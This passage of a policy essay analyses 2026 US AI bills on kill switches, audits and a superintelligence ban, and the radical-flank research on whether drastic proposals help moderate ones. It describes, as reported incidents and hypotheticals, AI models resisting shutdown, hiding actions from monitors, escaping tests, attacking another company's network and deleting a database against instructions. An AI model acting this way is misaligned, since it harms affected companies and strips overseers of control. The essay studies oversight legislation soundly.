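Purely personal, academic and noncommercial services are exempt. A lab that has spent billions of dollars on a model but sold nothing would also be exempt at first, because it has no revenue. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses but could still lower the thresholds.

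Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended behavior by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model hiding an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or shut it down
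- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second category requires a minimum level of harm. The agent in the previous section escapes from a test, breaks into another company's network and does $40 million of damage. California's SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report this. Under Lieu's bill, the damage is also too small for the second category, but the escape fits the fourth, so the developer would have to report it and the department could order a shutdown.

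The breadth of the fourth category could also cause trouble. If a bank's engineer tells an AI agent to leave a database alone and the agent deletes it, the agent has arguably disobeyed an instruction in a "high-stakes context", one of the bill's examples of lost control. The department might receive many such reports. But an order must be proportionate to the incident, so a company should not lose its main product over one deleted database.

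The bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so its lawyers could have argued that the breach was exempt. The bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which hardly describes an attack on an outside company. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", an odd omission for a kill switch law because it leaves doubt about whether the best-known incident of the summer would count.

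To issue an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

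Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the $500 million revenue test would owe its whole year's revenue from the technology after

$500 million ÷ $20 million per day = 25 days

Before imposing the fine, the department would have to hold a hearing and consider whether the company had acted in good faith. Minor violations that a company fixed within 30 days would not count.

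### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as a bill about audits and transparency reports. Most of the bill covers these, but it also contains the emergency orders and ten-year prison terms described at the start.

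The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP into three groups:

| Developer | Test over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None beyond the training run | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and register |
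| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering, which makes registration close to a permit on paper. But the company only has to file a form with its owners' names and contact details and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which is very small for a company of that size.

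The verifier's job goes well beyond the audits in Illinois, where an auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the plan itself is adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier puts a model's benefits at $10 billion a year and the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1 percent:

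0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The model passes easily. If the true chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to tell these two cases apart, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment. The test also allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one. People accept that trade-off for medicines, but perhaps would not want to accept it for a risk of extinction.

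If the verifier recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The bill leaves the rules on when corrections must be made to later regulations.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers come with much more procedure than those in Lieu's bill. An order could cover a whole model or only certain users and uses. It would apply to modified versions and, unless it stated otherwise, to later models trained largely on the first one's output. A company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, though the secretary could skip this if the danger was too close. The company could then apply for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. If the company applied on day 2 and got its answer on day 32, the provisional order would lapse on day 39 unless a final order had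 replaced it.

During those weeks no court could lift the order, unless the company argued that the law itself or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. Once there was a final order, a judge could set it aside on the ordinary ground that the agency had acted unreasonably. Final orders last 90 days, but the secretary could renew them any number of times with a fresh finding. One provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model offline for

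45 + (4 × 90) = 405 days

That's longer than the one-year emergency a president could have declared under the RAAIA, although it would affect one developer rather than the whole industry, and a judge could intervene.

The two House bills would also respond to different events. Homeland Security could issue an order if a model hid a trivial action from its monitors, but Commerce could not, because nothing catastrophic would be imminent. Commerce, but not Homeland Security, might act against a model that could help design a biological weapon but had done nothing wrong yet. The bills could also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act has a clause that makes its own procedure exclusive unless another law expressly refers to that clause, and the kill switch bill doesn't. The clause would have blocked the June action against Anthropic only if the government had based the action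 in substantial part on that ground.

Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose much of what they had just enacted. The bill bars them from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. State laws on child safety, state purchasing and the use of AI would survive. The bill doesn't list shutdown orders among the forbidden subjects, so California might still be able to create the emergency power its agencies recommended in November.

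### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493.

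The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the summary's definition would have covered a product that had just gone on sale. The bill as introduced covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A separate definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

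The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" makes that concession much smaller. These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. There are six. Going by the sponsors' and reporters' accounts, they are roughly the abilities to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
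- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions
- resist commands to shut down

The bill would also immediately pause the development of advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A training run that size would cost about $14 million at the earlier prices, a tenth of the cost of a run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold. GPT-4, released in 2023, would meet the definition, according to the public estimate of its training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would not meet it, and neither House bill would cover that model either.

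The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. The bill sets no fixed end date, so a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by hiring slowly. After the pause, superintelligence would remain banned, and companies would need a federal charter, which is a form of license, to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes.

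Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

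### How the bills compare with the RAAIA

| | RAAIA, 2024 draft | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Duties from 10²⁴ FLOP; permits for the most capable or dangerous | More than $100 million of computing power and $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Pause and charters from 10²⁵ FLOP; ban on superintelligence and its precursors |
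| Permission | Permits for hardware, training, weights and release | None | Registration only | Charter, advance plan and approval before release |
| Who is in charge | New agency | Homeland Security | Commerce | New cabinet department |
| Emergency powers | Could halt the whole field for up to a year | Orders to one company after an incident, with no expiry date | Orders to one developer for 45 days, then 90 at a time | Immediate pause for the whole field until rules exist |
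| Prison | 10 to 25 years for felonies | None | Up to 10 years for willfully defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years |
| Companies' penalties | Fines and strict liability | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day | "Corporate death penalty" |

Sanders and Casar's bill has a shorter maximum prison sentence than the RAAIA but goes further overall, because the 2024 draft had no permanent ban and would have let companies keep training while the agency got organized. The two House bills are much milder than the RAAIA on permits but adopt some of its logic on emergencies. A Republican sponsored a criminal penalty for defying an AI shutdown order, though its maximum sentence equals the RAAIA's minimum for a felony.

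The bills also differ on who may change the rules. The RAAIA made it easier for officials to tighten the rules than to loosen them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department loosen the rules by raising the act's thresholds, but not tighten them by lowering the thresholds. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could bring those models under the act. Homeland Security could move its thresholds in either direction.

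The drafters borrowed from California's SB 1047 and SB 53, but there is little sign that any of them copied from the RAAIA. The kill switch bill measures computing power in dollars at cloud prices and uses the same $100 million figure as SB 1047. Its $500 million revenue test also appears in SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe closely follows SB 53's, with the same 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Safety groups sponsored both California bills, so their ideas reached Congress through bills that a legislature had already debated and amended.

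The best evidence of direct borrowing from an advocacy group is in the superintelligence bill. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement defined superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the bill's second definition is almost the same. The resemblance suggests that the bill's drafters knew MIRI's text or something based on it, but the two groups could have arrived at the phrase independently. The 10²⁵ threshold is weaker evidence because, although ControlAI had proposed licenses at that level, the European Union's AI Act already used the same number.

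Lieu and his Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, were also in touch with advocates before they introduced their bill. PYMNTS reported that their press release included statements of support from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. This shows that the sponsors and the groups cooperated in promoting the bill, but no public evidence establishes whether any of the groups suggested wording.

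### Who supported the bills and who objected

ControlAI, which has openly proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence, endorsed the kill switch as a first step. This gives people who make the foot-in-the-door argument a better example than anything in the fight over SB 1047. It is weaker evidence about the sponsors, because Moran said AI was going to keep advancing "and it should", which is hard to reconcile with a ban.

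Other safety advocates did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which had supported the kill switch bill, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that AI companies should have to prove their products safe before release, opposed Sanders's plan on the day it was announced. Their positions contradicted the claim that everyone who wanted strong rules for AI secretly wanted a ban.

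Some of the ban's supporters worked in the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current course. ABC News reported that several other employees of AI companies had signed on. They are a small part of the workforce, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

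In a speech at the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He believed the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did. However well Congress defines the terms of a domestic ban, someone who accepts that premise will see it as letting China get there first.

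The most detailed criticism came from Del Schlangen in Reason on November 19. He argued that the bill would punish people for what AI systems could do rather than for any harm done. He also pointed out that the sponsors had inadvertently condemned existing products. Their press release said that today's models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which the bill would forbid. If the sponsors were right, the leading companies would possess illegal systems on the day the bill became law.

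Schlangen's reading of the text is convincing, although the sponsors may not have wanted that result. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. That suggests a company whose model could hack would get help fixing it, while only a true superintelligence would have to be destroyed. But the bill would need a clear grace period for this to work, because otherwise the company would be committing a crime by possessing the model while repairing it. Removing the ability to speed up AI research might also be impossible without ruining the model, because that ability depends on general skills such as writing software.

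He also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The RAAIA treated a reckless failure to meet a requirement as a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail. A developer can much more easily be reckless about a precursor trait than about an ordinary permit requirement, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. An engineer who suspected that the next model might be good at deceiving people, and trained it anyway, would have reason to fear prosecution.

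In October, the law professor Kevin Frazier, who had criticized New York's RAISE Act, turned to shutdown powers. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, called it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Both House bills specify who would decide, but they name different departments. Both also let officials choose from a range of responses, from slowing a model down to turning it off, which is probably sensible because hospitals and power companies may depend on a model that has gone wrong elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act is clearer than the kill switch bill about when officials could act, because it requires an imminent catastrophe and defines one.

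Klaassen and Frazier also cited a Politico poll from September 2026. Six in ten American adults considered the possibility that AI would "someday destroy humanity" at least a moderate risk, and half wanted a pause in development. These numbers are high for an idea that Senator Cruz had compared to *Terminator* three years earlier, but they don't show majority support for S. 5493. "Moderate risk" could mean a 1 percent chance to one person and a 30 percent chance to another, and someone who favors a pause may never have considered whether an engineer should go to prison for breaking it.

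Opponents seem to have little use now for the 2024 draft, the RAAIA, though it may still come up in lobbying meetings or on podcasts. By the fall of 2026, someone who wanted to warn that AI safety advocates would jail developers had a better example in a sitting senator's bill than in the 2024 draft, which no legislator had sponsored. Schlangen made his case from the text of the bill and its sponsors' press release, and Trump talked about China and global control.

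### The bills in December, and Casar's narrower ban

All three bills were still pending in early December, about a month before they expire. By October 5, the kill switch bill had gained at least eleven cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and the House had held no roll-call vote on it (PolicyRisk (2026)). Most of the cosponsors joined in September and October, after Sanders had announced his ban. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced. S. 5493 was unlikely to pass from the start, in a Congress that Republicans controlled and that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

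Casar is planning a smaller bill for the next Congress. On November 5 the research group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would stop companies from pursuing recursive self-improvement unchecked until people had better control of the situation. He thought the bill might even win some Republican votes.

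A narrower bill would avoid several of the problems with S. 5493, since it wouldn't need a cabinet department or a definition of superintelligence and wouldn't outlaw a model for being able to deceive someone. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. Schlangen noted that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The nearest thing to a definition is the first precursor trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

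The phrase "greatly accelerate" could make it illegal for a company to use AI to write most of its code, to let AI agents choose and run experiments that researchers then review, or to ask a model to design its successor and train whatever it proposes. A ban on AI that designs its successor without human input, which is how California's agencies describe the problem, would cover only the last of these, and a company could evade it by having an employee approve each design without reading it. ControlAI ran into the same difficulty in 2024 when it proposed to forbid AI that improves other AI. A workable bill would have to permit some ways of using AI agents to choose and run experiments and forbid others. Much of the speed-up may come from this kind of work, and it is also where an inspector would have the most trouble telling who made the decisions.

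## Whether drastic drafts helped or hurt moderate bills

The AI Kill Switch Act and the superintelligence ban were before the same Congress, and many safety advocates wanted one without the other. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extremists on its moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates. A legislator who would never vote for a ban may find requiring incident reports reasonable by comparison. Or the legislator may decide that everyone who worries about AI secretly wants a ban, and vote against requiring incident reports too. Psychologists call the first effect contrast and the second assimilation.

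### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organizations from the 1950s to 1970 to learn whether black radicals had provoked a backlash that hurt the whole movement (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He counted donations from outside donors, including churches, labor unions, foundations and corporations (Morgan, 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*). Haines found that these donors gave more to moderate groups as other groups became more radical. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he argued that the radicals had furthered many of the moderates' goals.

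His figures can't show that the radicals caused the increase. Donors were also watching police attack peaceful marchers on television and might have given more anyway. Donations are also very different from votes in a legislature.

Whether a group or bill counts as radical depends on what it is compared with. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, cites Martin Luther King's organization as an example of the radical side in Haines's work because it was more confrontational than the NAACP. Among AI bills, SB 1047 was mild compared with the RAAIA but drastic compared with SB 53.

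### Experiments on protest

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 Americans in total, designed to test for causation. In the larger one, 1,656 people read about a fictional climate group, Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, others that its members damaged property and threw stones at oil workers' cars. The researchers separately varied the group's goal, which was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year.

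Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments and circulated petitions. They rated their support for it on a 100-point scale:

| First group's tactics | First group has a moderate goal | First group has a radical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Violent or destructive | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the second from 69.3 to 73.2. That is a small effect, because people's answers differed by far more than four points. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread, gives

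3.84 ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

A randomly chosen person who had read about the stone throwers would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The other experiment, with 1,116 people and two animal rights groups, found almost the same standardized effect. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

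The radical goal made no clear difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment, but it greatly reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 on a seven-point scale, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) had already shown that extreme protest, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, reduced support for movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. The paper reported six experiments with 3,399 participants in all, according to Psyciencia. These results are compatible with those of Simpson and colleagues, because a group can lose support through its own behavior while a calmer group in the same movement gains some.

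### Just Stop Oil

A 2024 study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. YouGov surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, according to Social Change Lab's early account of the research.

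The United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may have caused some of the rise. A better test is whether the people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were also the ones who warmed to Friends of the Earth. They were, but only slightly. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points of extra support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points:

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

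Britons' average support for the moderate campaigners rose by 0.06 points, and the link with awareness of Just Stop Oil, even if causal, explains only about a third of that increase. Support for climate policies did not rise. It had no significant relationship with awareness of Just Stop Oil, and the estimate was slightly negative. For anyone trying to pass a law, the result on policies is more important than the one on campaigners.

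Other researchers have had mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, found that extreme protest reduced support for measures such as a carbon tax and did not help a more moderate group. In two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, extreme protest turned people against the activists but not against climate action (described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt tested British adults' reactions to a sample of 100 real news articles, and the preliminary results matched the title.

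### From a blocked road to a draft law

The RAAIA had a radical agenda, at least by the standards of American technology law, but its authors used completely ordinary tactics. They wrote a document and asked for meetings. The closest comparison in the climate experiment is therefore the top row of the table, where the first group is peaceful and only its goal changes. Support for the moderate group was 1.75 points higher when the goal was radical. With about 414 people in each condition, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

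1.96 × 28 × √(2 ÷ 414) ≈ 3.8 points

so the true effect could be anywhere from two points of harm to more than five points of help. Advocates who argue that an extreme proposal makes a modest one look good can't cite this research for it, and neither can people who say that it poisons the well.

Voters' reactions to the RAAIA hardly matter, because very few voters ever heard of it. Congressional staff did, and they differ from survey respondents because they know which group wrote what, or can find out with a phone call, and lobbyists on both sides tell them what to conclude. Green-Lowe's experience matches one finding from the experiments, that a radical demand hurt the group that made it. When his colleagues raised the idea of a pause with staffers, the meetings ended quickly. He didn't report whether those staffers then thought better or worse of other safety groups.

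Legislators may also react to a threat. Some of the donors in Haines's study may have funded moderates because they feared what would happen if moderates failed. Similarly, an AI company might accept audits to avoid permits. But this works only if permits are a real possibility, which they hardly are when the bill requiring them has no sponsor.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledged another limit of their design, which is that participants read about the two groups minutes apart, making a contrast more likely. If weeks had passed, or if opponents had persuaded people that the two groups were one, the benefit might have disappeared or turned into harm. Opponents of AI safety bills often tried to persuade people of this. In one article, Chilson went straight from the RAAIA to SB 1047 and described both as products of the same movement, which left readers who accepted this with no moderate group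 to prefer.

### Messages about AI

Recent studies of opinion about AI have mostly tested messages rather than whether one group affects another's reputation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not mobilized the public. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes the accompanying message test of 1,063 people, in which jobs and children were the themes with the most potential to get people to act. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

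By the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious was getting better results with a message that included catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The message that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes. These were focus groups without a control group, so they can't show how much the order mattered. The difference from the 2025 result may come from the incidents, or from mentioning familiar problems first.

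Some AI activists also use radical tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat purportedly made by an activist, who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI, a separate group, both condemned violence. The experiments suggest that an episode like this would affect opinion of moderate groups more than any draft law would, though the direction is hard to predict.

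### What would count as evidence

To show that a drastic text changed the fate of a moderate bill, someone would have to show that the people who decided knew about the text, that they changed their position afterwards, and that lobbying or events don't explain the change just as well. Outcomes alone are poor evidence. Suppose Newsom had a 60 percent chance of vetoing SB 1047 if the RAAIA had no effect, and a 65 percent chance if it did harm. For a person who considered both stories equally likely beforehand, the veto raises the probability of harm to only

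0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.60) = 52 percent

A mention of the RAAIA in Newsom's veto message would have been far more informative, because he would have been very unlikely to mention the draft if it didn't matter to him.

| Moderate measure | Drastic text at the time | What to expect if it helped | What to expect if it hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | RAAIA | Supporters defend the bill as the mild alternative, and it needs fewer concessions | Legislators or the governor cite the draft against the bill |
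| State laws, 2025 and 2026 | ControlAI's and MIRI's plans, the superintelligence statement | Strong provisions survive | Bills fail or shrink as the campaign for a ban grows |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Sanders and Casar's ban | Legislators from both parties join after the ban appears | Republicans stay away, and opponents treat the two bills as one |

**SB 1047.** The California Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, but agreed to the final version by only 30 to 9 in August, although Wiener had made it much milder. This shift fits the theory that the RAAIA did harm, since Chilson's article came out between the two votes. But so did the startups' letters and the appeals from Pelosi and other members of Congress, which California Democrats were much more likely to care about than an article in a libertarian magazine.

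The public explanations also give little sign that the RAAIA hurt SB 1047. Newsom's veto message dealt with the bill's design, and Wiener attributed his amendments to Anthropic's concerns, the state budget and the need for votes. The draft may have lost the bill a few supporters, but the record doesn't show it. There is little sign that the RAAIA helped, either. If it had made SB 1047 look moderate, Wiener might not have had to make such large concessions.

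Among the state laws, Illinois's is the most useful case because its legislators voted after all the drastic texts in the table's second row had appeared. The state House passed SB 315, which included yearly audits that California had dropped, by 110 to 0. If the campaign for a ban had badly damaged the reputation of milder rules, at least a few Republicans would probably have voted no. The result doesn't show that the campaign helped, though. Illinois was adapting a law that the big companies already had to obey in California, so voting for it carried little risk.

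SB 53 passed easily a year after the more demanding SB 1047 failed, but its passage doesn't show whether the contrast with SB 1047 helped. SB 53 required less of companies, so they would have found it easier to accept even if nobody had written SB 1047. Newsom's own experts had also recommended much of it.

The change of administration makes it harder to tell whether drastic drafts helped or hurt moderate bills. After January 2025 the White House opposed new rules for frontier AI, which gave Democratic states a reason to act without Congress and companies a reason to hope for federal preemption, regardless of any think tank's draft.

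**The AI Kill Switch Act.** Events in the fall of 2026 seem to support the idea that a drastic bill helps moderate bills. Sanders announced his ban on September 3, and most of the kill switch bill's known cosponsors joined that month or the next. On September 14, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That power is closer to the RAAIA's deployment permit than anything in the two House bills.

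The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws also seemed to be softening. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a November 19 summary from Trahan's office described a version that would preempt weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, though she had not yet published the text.

But in the same September as the ban, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products might threaten humanity's existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credited those warnings with reviving the moderate bills. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing program, citing "rogue AI agent swarms." Hawley had already called that program "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*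 (2026), months before Sanders's ban could make it look mild by comparison.

The midterm elections better explain the FRONTIER Act's change of direction. Democrats won the House on November 3, and on November 18 they elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. He had said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. Trahan's office published its new summary the next day. The timing doesn't prove Lieu was the reason, but Trahan and Obernolte needed Democratic votes far more than they needed to look different from Sanders.

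The evidence that the ban hurt moderate bills is no stronger. Only two of the kill switch bill's first eleven or so cosponsors were Republicans. Speaker Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", but both had resisted AI regulation long before September. Conservative coverage of the ban could have made things worse for other bills, and Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* put the ban's penalties in its headline. But Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, didn't withdraw, and the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

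A survey experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could describe the ban to half of their participants before asking everyone about the AI Kill Switch Act. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point effect like the one Simpson and colleagues found, they would need about

16 × (28 ÷ 4)² = 784 people per group

Running this experiment on legislators would not work, because even with all 535 members of Congress, it could reliably detect only effects of about seven points or more. Interviews with staff and records of negotiations would be more useful, but they usually come out years later, if at all.

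### Advocates' arguments about tactics

The best argument for drastic proposals is that legislators can't respond to a danger that nobody has described to them. According to *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, ControlAI learned this from experience. It began with short campaigns on subjects such as deepfakes and the EU's AI Act, then raised money for a sustained campaign about superintelligence and extinction. It first used traditional methods for that campaign but couldn't tell how much they had achieved, so it switched to telling legislators about the danger directly. Opponents also can't embarrass a group by exposing a goal it has already stated. Chilson's articles had force partly because he could present the RAAIA as a revelation, which opponents can't do with a plan whose authors describe it to every legislator they meet.

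Supporters of drastic bills can also argue that they seem to do moderates little harm. If a radical goal seriously hurt other groups, Simpson and colleagues should have seen some sign of it. A drastic bill also gives legislators something to adopt after a disaster.

People who prefer moderation can accept most of this and still object that AI safety advocates shouldn't rely on radical proposals to make moderate ones look reasonable. Ostarek's colleagues at Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. AI safety groups are small and often share donors and former employees, so an opponent can present them as one network without much exaggeration. Moderates then have to answer for proposals they didn't write. They may also depend on the trust of a few Republicans, who could lose a primary over an association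 with Sanders.

Moderate groups can reduce this risk by publicly disagreeing with the radicals, as Brendan Steinhauser did when he declined to endorse the ban. Simpson and colleagues expected such distancing to strengthen the contrast between moderates and radicals. It works less well for a group that privately hopes for the ban and calls the moderate bill a first step, because opponents will quote the "first step" description. ControlAI did call the kill switch a first step, which may have been honest with legislators but hurt the bill's chances. How much it hurt depends on how many undecided Republicans noticed, and none of them has said whether they did.
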